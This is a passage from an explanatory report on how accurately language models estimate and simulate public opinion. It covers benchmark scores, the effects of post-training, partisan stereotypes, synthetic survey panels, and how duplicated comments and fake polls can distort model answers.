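| 30 answers written in a row | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.244 |

An even split, which uses no information, scored 0.363. GPT-4 looked much worse or clearly better than that, depending on how it was asked. Part of the error in the middle row is unavoidable, because 30 random draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

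A test with a biased coin helps explain the poor result for letter probabilities. The researchers told a model how likely the coin was to land heads and asked it for a flip. The probability the model gave "H" was often far from the one in the prompt, but its strings of 30 flips and stated percentages were much closer. So a model can give badly wrong letter probabilities even when the prompt contains the right figure.

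The method also changes what the benchmark measures. The model estimates public opinion only when it is asked to state percentages. The other two methods collect the model's own answers or those of a character it is playing.

Researchers can instead describe many different people to a model and collect one answer for each. This often fails to produce more varied answers. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes a test with American personas and five Pew questions. On three of them, between 97% and 100% of GPT-6 Sol's personas chose the same side. The model's answers differed from the real survey by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 28 for the much older GPT-4.1 mini. Results in Korean were similar, and reweighting GPT-6 Sol's personas to match the survey's mix of sex, age, education and region barely changed them.

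Personas can also introduce stereotypes. In the book questions, models playing Democrats chose "very unlikely" to read a given book 13% of the time, while actual Democrats chose it 33% of the time. Text that often links Democrats with reading could have caused this error, but a benchmark can't identify the cause.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets on opinions, choices and judgments, with participants from more than 130 countries. Their score measures improvement over an even split:

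S = 100 × (1 − TV between model and people / TV between even split and people).

In practice, they divide by the average for the whole dataset, because the simple formula doesn't work when people are evenly split. With the simple formula, model A in the city council example scores −50 and model B scores −25.

The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80 out of 100, and ten did worse than predicting an even split among the answers. Larger models scored higher, but extra reasoning before answering made little difference. Models did better on ordinary survey questions than on moral dilemmas or gambles. They did especially badly on conspiracy beliefs and manipulative personality traits. Hu and colleagues think post-training may discourage models from imitating these.

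The most current scores come from Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, published on December 1. They asked 13 of their 16 models to state the percentages for each question, so most of the scores measure estimates of public opinion. The three smallest models struggled to state percentages, so the researchers had them answer as individual respondents and used the probabilities of their answers. Bang and colleagues express accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally accurate on average:

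r = V / G,

where G is the average squared error of the model's percentages, added up over the options, and V is the average of Σ p_k(1 − p_k), the variance of one person's answer. If the city council question stood for a whole survey, V would be 0.70 and G would be 0.125 for model A and 0.075 for model B. The models would be worth 5.6 and 9.3 people.

On 961 older questions, including some from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, the models' estimates were as accurate as a survey of 6 to 23 people. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 23, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 21. A survey of 23 people has a typical error of about 10 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people 60 to 40. Guessing an even split matched a survey of 4 people, and using another population's real answer to the same question matched one of 10. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, the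 range was higher, at 7 to 49, probably because most of those polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models did better.

These scores can't be compared with OpinionQA's to measure progress, because the questions, the distance measure and the method of asking have all changed. The strongest recent models clearly beat an even split when they state percentages, but the persona results suggest that their own answers have not improved in the same way.

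### What post-training does to the answers

Early benchmark results suggested that post-training was one cause of the mismatch, and later work has compared base models with the assistants built from them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) reports the Jensen–Shannon distance between model answers and American survey answers for several such pairs. From base model to assistant, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. It rose only from 0.40 to 0.42 for a pair of GPT-3 models, but the exact relationship between those two models is unclear.

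The paper attributes this partly to the training objective, which pushes a base model toward the frequencies in its corpus. But those frequencies match the public's only if each text comes from a different, randomly chosen person, which isn't the case when text is repeated. A base model's closer match with the public therefore doesn't show that its corpus is representative of the public. An even split of answers can also match survey results fairly well by accident.

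Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested one model at every stage of its development from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B into Tulu 3, an assistant built by other developers. Each version answered six World Values Survey questions as respondents from 12 countries, based on short descriptions of those people. The second column of figures gives the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the real answers, so 1 means the simulated respondents disagreed as much as the real ones.

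| Stage | Answers that matched the respondent's | Spread compared with people | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| After training on example answers | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| After preference optimization | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Training on example answers, the first stage of post-training, removed about half the spread, and the later stages hardly changed it. The base model had the same spread for five Western countries as for the other seven, but after the first stage, the ratio was 0.81 for the Western countries and 0.43 for the others.

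But the base model may not have contained more information about people's opinions. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would have matched 52.6% of respondents, more than any of the four versions did, and the base model's average error was larger than the assistants'. Its distribution of answers could have been closer to the respondents' because its mistakes were more varied. It also received the questions in a different format, since a base model doesn't use a chat template.

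The narrowing isn't easy to undo with more random sampling. Ziaei trained two assistants further on survey answers and then made their word choice more random. For the larger one, the added randomness changed at most 3.7% of the answers and left the distance from the human distributions about the same. Different training may work better, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports nearly human variety after about 3,000 survey examples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tested Olmo 3 on 15 tasks at successive training stages and found that the loss of variety depended on the post-training data and was in the model's weights rather than in the format of its answers.

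Post-training improves accuracy on some questions. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and grouped the questions by how divided people were. Post-training raised scores by as much as 40 points where people mostly agreed, and the gain shrank almost linearly as disagreement grew (r = −0.942). The gain reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, which is roughly a 76–24 split on a yes-or-no question. On the most divided questions, the base models did better.

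Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from letter probabilities but asked the assistants to state percentages, so the difference between the two groups combines the effect of post-training with the effect of how the answers were collected. They estimate that post-training adds 6.46 points directly and subtracts 1.74 by making answers less varied, but some of the direct gain may come from asking for percentages.

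Controlled experiments provide clearer evidence that post-training can make a model's answers one-sided. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models toward one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, even on topics the training had left out. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer expressed it. Dierking and colleagues note that real post-training combines many objectives, so their experiment doesn't establish how it has affected any particular assistant.

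The mathematics of reinforcement learning shows how this could hide or exaggerate the influence of a corpus. If training keeps the assistant close to its base model, the best possible assistant gives each answer a probability proportional to

base probability × exp(β × reward),

where a larger β lets the reward count for more. Suppose that a base model opposes a policy in 80% of its answers, like the posts in the original example, and that graders prefer supportive answers. If β times the difference in reward is 2, the assistant opposes the policy 35% of the time. If it is 4, the figure is 7%.

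Suppose the spammer's 100 copies raise the base model's opposition from 80% to 85%. With moderate post-training, the assistant's opposition would rise from 35% to 43%, a larger increase than the base model's. With strong post-training, it would rise only from 7% to 9%. An assistant's distance from the public therefore isn't enough to determine how much its corpus contributed, even if the direction of the error is known.

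The evidence on post-training is mixed. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of training with human feedback and found no strong effect on which countries' opinions their model resembled most. Multiple-choice tests may also exaggerate the narrowing. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) reports that in open-ended answers to disputed questions, the base version of Llama 2 usually took one side, while the assistant version more often presented both. The assistant's answers varied less from one attempt to the next, but each contained a wider range of views.

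### What a score can reveal about repeated text

A benchmark score measures the size of an error, and repeated text is only one possible cause. Others are the order of the options, the method of asking, post-training, and differences between people who write online and those who don't. The effect of repetition could also be too small to notice. The spammer's copies moved the corpus share by five percentage points, which is half the best model's typical error on a question that divides people 60 to 40.

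Bang and colleagues found that when the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. They suggest that models draw on much the same public record. Either repeated text or missing information in that record could produce shared errors, so agreement between models doesn't identify the cause.

The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without the repeated text and give both versions the same benchmark. Researchers would need to record the direction of each change as well as the score. If the repeated text moved a model from A's answers about the city council to B's, the share expressing trust would drop by 45 points while alignment stayed at 0.82. Researchers should also train a third version that differs only in its random starting values, to measure how much answers vary when the text stays the same.

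Researchers could compare a model's errors with corpus shares across many questions without retraining the model. But testing whether the error (the model's share minus the population share) rises with the corpus share minus the population share can detect an influence that doesn't exist. Suppose four questions have population shares of 40%, 60%, 40% and 60%, and corpus shares of 40%, 40%, 60% and 60%. A model that answers 50% every time has errors of +10, −10, +10 and −10 points, while the corpus differs from the public by 0, −20, +20 and 0 points. Although the model ignored both the public and the corpus, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.5, which would suggest that its answers fall halfway between the two.

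The population share causes the trouble because it is subtracted on both sides. A better method is to fit

model share = a + b × corpus share + d × population share.

For a model that always answers 50%, b and d are both 0. If the model follows the corpus, b is near 1, and if it follows the public, d is near 1. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers would calculate the corpus share with and without the duplicate copies and check which version better predicts the model's answers. Using the base model would prevent post-training from affecting the result.

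The choice of survey also matters. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 people on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, but only 13 to 79 on the other older surveys. Bang and colleagues suspect that it had memorized published results. If so, famous surveys are a poor test of whether repeated opinions influence the model, because it can draw on those results instead. A recent local poll would be a much better test if its subject had attracted many posts but had not been polled before.

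## How accurately models estimate public opinion when asked

To find out whether a model misjudges public opinion, researchers have to ask it what percentage of people hold a view and compare the answer with a poll, preferably one newer than the model's training text.

### How large the errors are

The best evidence on current models comes from Bang and colleagues, who asked them to estimate the results of 250 poll questions from October and November 2026 without web search. The estimates were as accurate as polls of 7 to 49 people, depending on the model. On a question that divides people 60 to 40, the worst model would typically be off by 19 percentage points and the best by 7.

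These averages combine questions with very different errors. In the same study's set of older questions, a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the total squared error of the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, so the average is a poor guide to accuracy on any single issue.

Earlier models had errors of a similar size on American polls. *Inferring the Public Mind* reports that GPT-4 was off by 4% to 9% on four recent Pew polls. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 did about as well on three others. Estimates from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans', but this skew was weaker in the newer models. Asking models to estimate percentages for society as a whole worked better than having them simulate individuals and averaging the answers.

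In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026), GPT-4o mini estimated groups' opinions much more accurately when asked directly than when it played their members. The study used 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans, and 20 groups defined by combinations of race, gender and ideology. When asked how a group would answer, the model's estimate of the average was off by 14.7% of the answer scale, or 14.7 points on a yes-or-no question. When the model instead played 20 members of each group, the error was about 10 points larger, and it often gave the same answer all 20 times.

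GPT-4o mini's estimates were least accurate for conservatives. Compared with moderates, the error was 6.5 points larger for very conservative groups and 4.6 points larger for conservative ones, but only about one point larger for liberal and very liberal groups. This measure doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. The survey came out seven months before the model's training cutoff, so its training data may have included some of the results, and it might do worse on new questions.

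### Harris and Trump in 2024

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) reports the direction of models' errors in a study of the 2024 presidential election. The study used answers that models had given almost daily during the campaign when asked what percentage of voters would rate a candidate favorably or unfavorably in an exit poll. The researchers compared the answers of nine model configurations with five polls from that summer and fall.

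All nine models overestimated Kamala Harris's favorability on average. The median estimate was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave estimates above 80%. The errors for Donald Trump were mostly between 5 and 10 points, with estimates too low compared with two of the polls and too high compared with the other three. Models with internet access were not consistently more accurate.

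The comparison isn't exact, because the prompt was about people who would vote, while three of the five polls covered all adults. Some models also refused to answer, so the results leave out the more cautious ones. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, gave figures for Trump but not for Harris. But neither problem is likely to explain an error of 30 points or more.

Parikh and colleagues suggest that models had less text to learn from about Harris, who became the candidate only in July, than about Trump, who had been in the news for a decade. This can't be the whole explanation. Pollsters had asked about Harris throughout her vice presidency, and her ratings were lower before she became the candidate. A model that relied on old polls should therefore have underestimated her ratings.

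A left-leaning corpus or a model's own preference for Democrats could have raised the estimates for Harris, but either one should also have lowered the estimates for Trump, which didn't happen consistently. The many published polls about Trump may have kept his estimates close to the truth, while having less polling on Harris may have made her estimates more susceptible to either bias. The study can't test this because it covers only two candidates.

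### Stereotypes of the parties

A model may also overestimate how much people agree with their party. In an unfinished draft, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had models play each of 17,673 respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study and answer 30 policy questions. Adding up the answers gives a predicted percentage for each party on each question, although the answers themselves are not estimates of public opinion. The table shows the median error across the 30 questions, in percentage points.

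| Model | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.4 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.9 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |

Every model in the study except GPT-5 mini was least accurate about Republicans. The errors for the whole public were much smaller than the errors for the parties, which is possible only if the party errors partly cancel out. For example, if two parties of equal size support a policy at 70% and 30%, and a model estimates 90% and 10%, it is off by 20 points for each party but still gets the public's 50% support right.

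The models seem to exaggerate partisan differences. When Shor and colleagues combined all the answers into a single left–right score, 26 of 27 models placed the two parties further apart than the real respondents were. The models also gave party membership more weight, and other characteristics less, than they had in people's answers.

Unequal posting within each party could explain this. The most partisan people post most and probably make each party look more extreme than it is, so a model that learned about Republicans and Democrats from their posts would put them too far apart. A model could also learn the stereotype from people who exaggerate how divided the parties are when they write about them. A general excess of left-leaning text can't explain the result, because it would move the estimates for both parties in the same direction.

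The problem may be mostly confined to role-play. When Bang and colleagues asked directly for the percentages for 20 groups, a model's errors for each group correlated with its errors for the whole public at 0.68 to 0.89. A model that overestimated support among the public usually overestimated it within each group too, so the errors didn't cancel out. But the models gave all these figures in one reply, which may have made the figures more consistent.

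Shor and colleagues conclude in the draft that synthetic respondents are much less accurate for rare combinations such as Black Republicans. Their figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo only partly support this. The model picked the majority side on half the questions for Black Republicans, compared with 80% for all Republicans, but its average error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans (26.9 points compared with 29.5). When the researchers shuffled the order of the details in the same 200 people's profiles 100 times, the predicted support for a policy varied by 6 to 20 points, depending on the question.

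### What people support and what they think others support

Americans themselves greatly underestimate public support for climate policy. About 67% support a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, but in a survey of 6,119 people by Gregg Sparkman and colleagues, the average guess was 37%. Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) analyze the survey's guesses in *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* Republicans and regular Fox News viewers were furthest off, but the average guess for several climate policies was more than 20 points too low in every demographic group.

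Estimating public opinion can mean answering either of two questions. The answer to "What percentage of Americans support a carbon tax?" is 67%, which a model can learn from polls. The answer to "What percentage do Americans think support it?" is 37%, and a good estimate has to account for how people misjudge public support. A model that answers 37% to the first question has picked up the public's mistake, and one that answers 67% to the second has not accounted for it.

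The first question would be a good test of what models learn from, because different kinds of text suggest different answers. Poll reports suggest 67%. Remarks about what everybody thinks probably suggest a lower figure, since the people who write them tend to underestimate support. The opinions themselves may suggest a higher one. In the sample of RefinedWeb that Ceron and colleagues labeled, 79% of the documents that took a position on environmental protection supported it, although that is a much broader subject than a carbon tax.

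Landgren and colleagues tested whether people underestimate support because they mostly know others who agree with them. In one of their models, people estimate support from the views of those they know. If a fraction f of the public supports a policy, the average supporter's estimate is

f × a / (f × a + (1 − f) × b),

where a is the chance of knowing any given supporter and b the chance of knowing any given opponent. With f at two-thirds, a supporter who knew both kinds of people equally often would estimate 67%. To arrive at 40%, the supporter would have to be three times as likely to know any given opponent as any given supporter. This is the reverse of keeping to one's own side, so like-minded company can't explain why supporters guess too low.

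The guesses became realistic when Landgren and colleagues added news media that overrepresented opposition. Such coverage, like a vocal minority, makes people see more opposition than there is. But the evidence that real media overrepresent opposition is mixed. An earlier study of television by some of the same researchers found mostly favorable coverage on CNN and mostly critical coverage on Fox News, with no clear slant overall.

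### Whether models confuse the two questions

In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) tested four models on the second kind of question. A survey in 125 countries had asked people whether they would give 1% of their household income to fight global warming, and how many others in their country they thought would. On average, people's guesses were 28.7 percentage points below the actual share. The models had to predict the average guess in each country. The table's first two columns give the average error in percentage points, and the last gives the gap each model predicted between actual and perceived willingness.

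| Model | Error, given only the country's name | Error, given also the actual share | Predicted difference, given all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 | 27.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 | 14.2 |

Claude and Llama did well, but the task is easier than it looks. Subtracting the average difference between actual and perceived willingness, 28.7 points, from each country's actual share would give estimates that are off by about 7 points on average, and the two models' errors were less than two points smaller. The 7-point figure is based on the published confidence interval, which implies that the difference had a standard deviation of about 9 points across countries.

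GPT-4o mini did worse after being told the actual share. Although the prompt specified that the question was about people's beliefs, not their actual willingness, the estimates of GPT-4o mini and Gemini fell about halfway between the believed and actual levels. These two models partly confused what people believe about others with what is true of others, while Claude and Llama mostly did not.

How Claude arrived at its estimates is unclear. The researchers gave the models false figures, such as 15% willingness in countries where most people were willing. If Claude had relied heavily on these figures, its average error should have risen sharply, but it rose by only 0.8 points. Swapping the names of countries also made little difference, which counts against the idea that Claude had simply memorized the survey. Powdthavee and Geiger argue that the models reason from the data in the prompt,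 but this explanation fits GPT-4o mini better, since its error rose by 5.3 points with the false figures.

The models were also asked to estimate public opinion on 24 American climate policies. Llama was off by an average of 3.7 points, Claude by 8.3 and GPT-4o mini by 17.0, while Gemini gave no estimates. Some of the surveys behind these figures had been widely reported, so remembering the results may have helped the models.

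The opposite confusion, where a model asked for actual support gives the public's mistaken guess, would matter more to someone who wants to know what the public thinks. This study can't detect it because the models only had to predict perceptions. Asking the same models about both actual and perceived support for the 24 policies would be an easy way to check.

### False consensus

People tend to think a choice is more common if they made it themselves than if they didn't, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. This can happen even when everyone's estimates are too low. For example, both Republicans and Democrats underestimated support for the carbon tax, but Republicans underestimated it more. If models have a similar tendency, an assistant's own opinions could distort its estimates of public opinion, whatever its corpus contains.

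*People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) adapted a 1977 experiment to test this. In one of its four stories, students vote on whether to write a term paper alone or in teams of three. Human participants choose an option and then estimate how many people would choose the same. The models' choices were too uniform for this procedure, since GPT-4 chose to work alone for all 40 student characters it played. So the researchers told each model which option it had chosen and asked only for the estimate.

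All four models showed the effect in three of the four stories, though it was generally weaker than in people. In the term paper story, Claude 3 Opus estimated that 60% of people would choose whichever option the prompt said it had chosen, working alone or in a team. GPT-4's estimate of how many would work alone hardly changed (60.0% and 59.7%). Asking the models to reason repeatedly reduced the effect.

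A person can reasonably assume that some others agree with them, because their own choice is a small piece of evidence about what people choose. An assigned choice isn't evidence, so the models should have ignored it. But the experiment may only show that models play a character who overestimates agreement, as real students do. It doesn't establish that opinions a model acquires in training influence its estimates in the same way.

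Models can also distinguish between how plausible a view is and how common it is. *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026) describes a pilot study in which models rated how plausible biased statements were, and 80% of the scores were 2 or lower. When the models were asked what proportion of people in society hold the view, only 47% of the scores were that low. The models apparently rated many statements as implausible but estimated that a fair number of people believed them, although scores for plausibility and for proportions aren't strictly comparable.

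A stronger test could build on the work of Dierking and colleagues, who trained models to take one side of a cultural disagreement. Researchers could ask such a model, before and after the training, what share of the public is on that side. Any change in its estimate would come from the model's own lean, because the training added no information about the public.

### Whether the errors fall where repetition would put them

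If models estimate public opinion by counting texts, their errors should lean toward the side that writes more. The overestimates of Harris and the Democratic skew of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fit this, since left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in the corpora that researchers have examined, but the inconsistent errors for Trump don't. The weaker skew in newer models is hard to interpret because developers changed both the corpora and the post-training. None of these studies measured what share of the corpus expressed the opinions they asked about, so they can't separate the effect of opinions that appear often in the text from that of a model's own lean.

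Errors should also be larger on questions that pollsters have rarely asked, and the evidence for this is more consistent. In weekly American polls from fall 2026, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as a poll of 75 people on 38 questions that appeared more than once, and as accurate as a poll of 28 people on 208 questions that appeared only once. For a question that divides people 60 to 40, the typical error would be about 6 points in the first group and 9 in the second.

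The polling company Verasight found a similar pattern with synthetic respondents, though it sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. Morris's *Synthetic Sampling Report* compared several models with a poll of 1,500 American adults and found average errors ranging from 4 to 23 points. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* reports an error of about 4 points for Trump's approval rating, but much worse results on new questions and on less polarized ones. The worse results on less polarized questions are also consistent with models relying on party stereotypes, which help little on issues that don't divide the parties.

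Accuracy is also lower in countries with less text online. Even Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were only about as accurate as a sample of 17 respondents on surveys from Africa and Latin America. In the study of climate perceptions, all four models had larger errors in countries that were poorer or had fewer internet users.

However, larger errors on rarely polled questions don't show that repetition caused them, because a lack of information also makes errors larger. The direction of the errors can help distinguish the two causes. Suppose that 70% of the public supports a proposal and 90% of the posts about it do. A model that has little information and hedges should estimate support between 50% and 70%, while a model that relies on the share of posts should estimate above 70%. Bang and colleagues are releasing their models' outputs, so other researchers could measure the corpus share for the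 208 questions and check the direction of the errors.

Outdated text, another possible cause, seems to explain little of the error in those polls. When Bang and colleagues put 29 recent results from other pollsters into the prompt, Claude Fable 5.2 improved only from 30 respondents to 31. The previous week's results from the same pollster brought it to 33. Results for other questions in the same survey, answered by the same people, brought it to 54, partly because many of those questions were closely related, such as ratings of several politicians.

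A chatbot with live search has an advantage if it can find a poll on the question. The internet-connected models of 2024 still overestimated support for Harris, even though many polls were available. Today's models may use search results much better, but Bang and colleagues excluded search, and there seems to be no comparable test that includes it. Such a test would need some questions that no pollster has asked, because searching for those returns articles and posts, and the model still has to estimate how many people they represent.

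## Using models as stand-ins for the public

Market researchers, officials and ordinary chatbot users already rely on models to find out what other people think, and repeated text could mislead each group differently. A company that uses synthetic respondents collects answers from characters a model plays. An official who has a model summarize public comments gets an account of the text in the prompt. Someone who asks a chatbot what most people think gets an estimate of public opinion.

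### Synthetic respondents in business and polling

Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers, sells simulations of customers and the public. Its website quotes executives at CVS Health, Suntory Beverages & Food, Banco Itaú and a private equity firm. According to AI CERTs' *Agentic Twins Polling Disrupts Market Research*, Simile raised $100 million in February 2026. Ipsos, a large polling company, is working with a Stanford laboratory on "digital twins", which imitate real survey respondents. Research Live's *New Qualtrics platform will use digital twins to simulate experience* reports that Qualtrics, which makes survey software, plans to offer them in 2027. Most of this information comes from the companies, so it is better evidence that there is demand for these simulations than that they are accurate.

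Gallup is testing Simile's method but promises not to use simulated responses for its published population estimates. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, explain that about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel gave in-depth interviews, starting in fall 2025, and that the simulated respondents draw on those interviews and on survey answers. Early results, particularly on topics similar to those of the interviews, were close enough to human answers for Gallup to continue.

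The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for US pollsters, published the guidance *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* in May 2026. In it, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) call synthetic responses the riskiest of the core uses of AI they consider. They see a place for them in testing a questionnaire before real people answer it, but are warier of using them to fill gaps in a survey, and warier still of "samples" with no human respondents. Their proposed rules would require researchers to disclose what the AI did, whether people checked its work, and how many human respondents took part. AAPOR's members had not yet voted on the rules when the guidance came out.

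How much repeated text could distort a synthetic panel depends on where the panel's answers come from. If a simulated customer is based on a long interview, the interview can outweigh the training data on the subjects it covers. On other subjects, and in panels without interviews, the model relies on what it learned in training. Suppose a few angry customers have filled forums with complaints about a redesigned app that most users like. A company that asks synthetic customers about the redesign might hear the same complaints from hundreds of them and conclude that the problem is widespread.

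Models' answers vary less than people's, which could make this worse. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports for Pew that some answers look nearly universal among synthetic respondents. *LLM Survey Simulation, Synthetic Panels, and AI Across the Survey Lifecycle* (2026), a digest of research, describes a similar result from Dalloul and Pfeifer, who compared five models with household surveys about inflation. The models' average forecast came within a percentage point of people's. But 44% to 70% of people gave answers more than three points from the most common one, and practically no synthetic respondents did. So if repetition made a minority opinion the model's most likely answer, a synthetic panel could make it look like almost everyone's opinion.

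Adding synthetic respondents doesn't fix an error they all share. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, built a panel from census records and about 15,000 real interviews, and had GPT-5.4 estimate the probability that each simulated person would choose each answer. Increasing the panel from 500 to 5,000 simulated people reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. A random sample of 5,000 real people would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points, but applying that margin to the synthetic panel would greatly overstate its accuracy.

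Repeating a study with a model can also give false reassurance. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a test in which Jahn and colleagues surveyed people about plant-based meat in three weekly waves and generated 21 synthetic datasets alongside. The synthetic datasets matched one another more closely than they matched the human answers. Getting the same result from a model three times therefore probably adds little evidence about what the public thinks.

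These studies don't identify repetition as the cause of any error, and the errors differ in direction. Smith found that synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups, whereas Morris and colleagues found that their simulated Democrats and Republicans were both too close to an even split. Asking for probabilities instead of a single choice may have made the simulated partisans more moderate. Morris and colleagues work for or with Verasight, which sells surveys of real people. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a test of synthetic data on 14 races. The typical error in the margin between the parties was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. The gap is smaller than the company's warnings might suggest, but Senate races are among the most heavily polled subjects.

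Synthetic respondents may be least reliable where companies would save the most money by using them. Rothschild and colleagues expect synthetic answers to be less accurate for populations that are harder and more expensive to reach. People who rarely answer surveys may also write little online, so more of the text about them would come from a few prolific members or from outsiders.

### Form letters and fake comments

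Government agencies that ask for public comments often receive the same text many times. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike, and received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's *Fake Comments* (2021) concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of them in support of the repeal, mostly by using real people's names without their consent. One college student who opposed the repeal submitted another 7.7 million under invented names.

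Deleting duplicates would not have solved the problem. Pew's 2017 analysis of the docket found that only 6% of the 21.7 million comments, about 1.3 million, were unique. The Attorney General's figures imply that roughly 4 million comments were not fake. Even if every unique comment was genuine, about 2.7 million genuine comments must have shared their wording with another comment. This estimate is rough because the two investigations didn't count exactly the same comments, but it suggests that most of the real people who took part sent a form letter or something like it.

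There is a good case for counting people who sign form letters in full. Many people have an opinion about a rule but lack the time or confidence to write about it, and signing a letter that an organization has drafted is an ordinary way to take part in politics. If 10,000 people sign the same letter, they had help with the writing, but they can still mean what it says.

In a hypothetical consultation, 600 people send identical letters against a plan, and a spammer sends 300 identical letters in favor under invented names. Another 100 people write their own comments, 70 in favor and 30 against.

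| What an official counts | Against | Total | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 630 | 1,000 | 63% |
| Distinct texts | 31 | 102 | 30% |
| Real people | 630 | 700 | 90% |

Here, removing duplicates makes the figure for participants much less accurate, because it removes the spam but also counts 600 opponents as one. Getting the right figure requires checking who sent each letter. Even the 90% describes only the people who commented, who may differ from everyone affected by the plan.

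When US agencies make rules, they have to consider the arguments and evidence in public comments, not count the comments as votes, and one copy of a letter is enough for that purpose. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, therefore recommended in 2021 that the government give agencies a common tool for finding duplicates. Still, campaigners and reporters cite comment totals, and an official may reasonably want to know whether an objection came from one person or 100,000.

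Governments have begun using language models to read some responses to public consultations. Consult, a tool the British government first used on a live consultation in 2025, groups responses by theme. There seems to be little public information on how such tools treat identical submissions. If a tool keeps every copy of a form letter, the letter can dominate the text from which the model identifies themes, and each copy adds to the count for every theme it mentions. If the tool keeps only one copy, it is more likely to pick up a rare argument, but the counts leave out most of the people who signed the letter.

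An agency could give the model one copy of each letter to find the arguments, and use ordinary software to count the verified senders. The counting should stay outside the model because the models that Schuster and colleagues tested gave far more weight to repeated text than to additional names. A model given one letter marked "signed by 600 people" might therefore give the signatures too little weight.

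Matching text will also become less useful as campaigns use models to write a different letter for every name. The 300 spam letters in the example would then look like individual comments. Deduplication would keep all of them while removing copies of a form letter that 600 people honestly signed, so it would favor campaigns that disguise their copies.

Summaries of product reviews raise the same problem, but a shop has an advantage over a government agency because it knows who bought the product. It can count each buyer once and ignore reviews from people who bought nothing, though it still misses satisfied customers who never write a review. One of AAPOR's proposed disclosure rules would suit both shops and public consultations, although it wasn't written for either. It would require a summary to give the number of human respondents, so someone would have to check whether 300 texts came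 from 300 people before presenting them as 300 opinions.

### Asking a chatbot what people think

People who ask a chatbot about public opinion usually can't see how many independent sources are behind the answer. *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) describes an example from the 2026 US midterm elections, in which a firm called Wedgewood Polls released a series of polls and then admitted, on October 20, that it had fabricated data. By then, several poll aggregators, including the *New York Times*, had picked up its numbers. One of them later removed 17 Wedgewood polls from its averages.

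Innovating for the Public Good monitored how seven AI and search services answered common voter questions about 63 competitive races. Wedgewood, a fake pollster, appeared in answers about 15 of them. Each aggregator that listed a Wedgewood poll added a reputable page to the web but no new respondents. The monitoring doesn't show that the number of listings mattered, since a chatbot with live search might have used the poll after finding it once.

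Another polling firm confessed in August of that year to faking results in two prominent races, according to *Synthetic everything is warping America* (Rothschild, 2026). One reason to expect good estimates from models is that they can rely on published polls instead of counting opinions. These cases weaken that reason, because a model that relies on polls will be right only if the polls are real.

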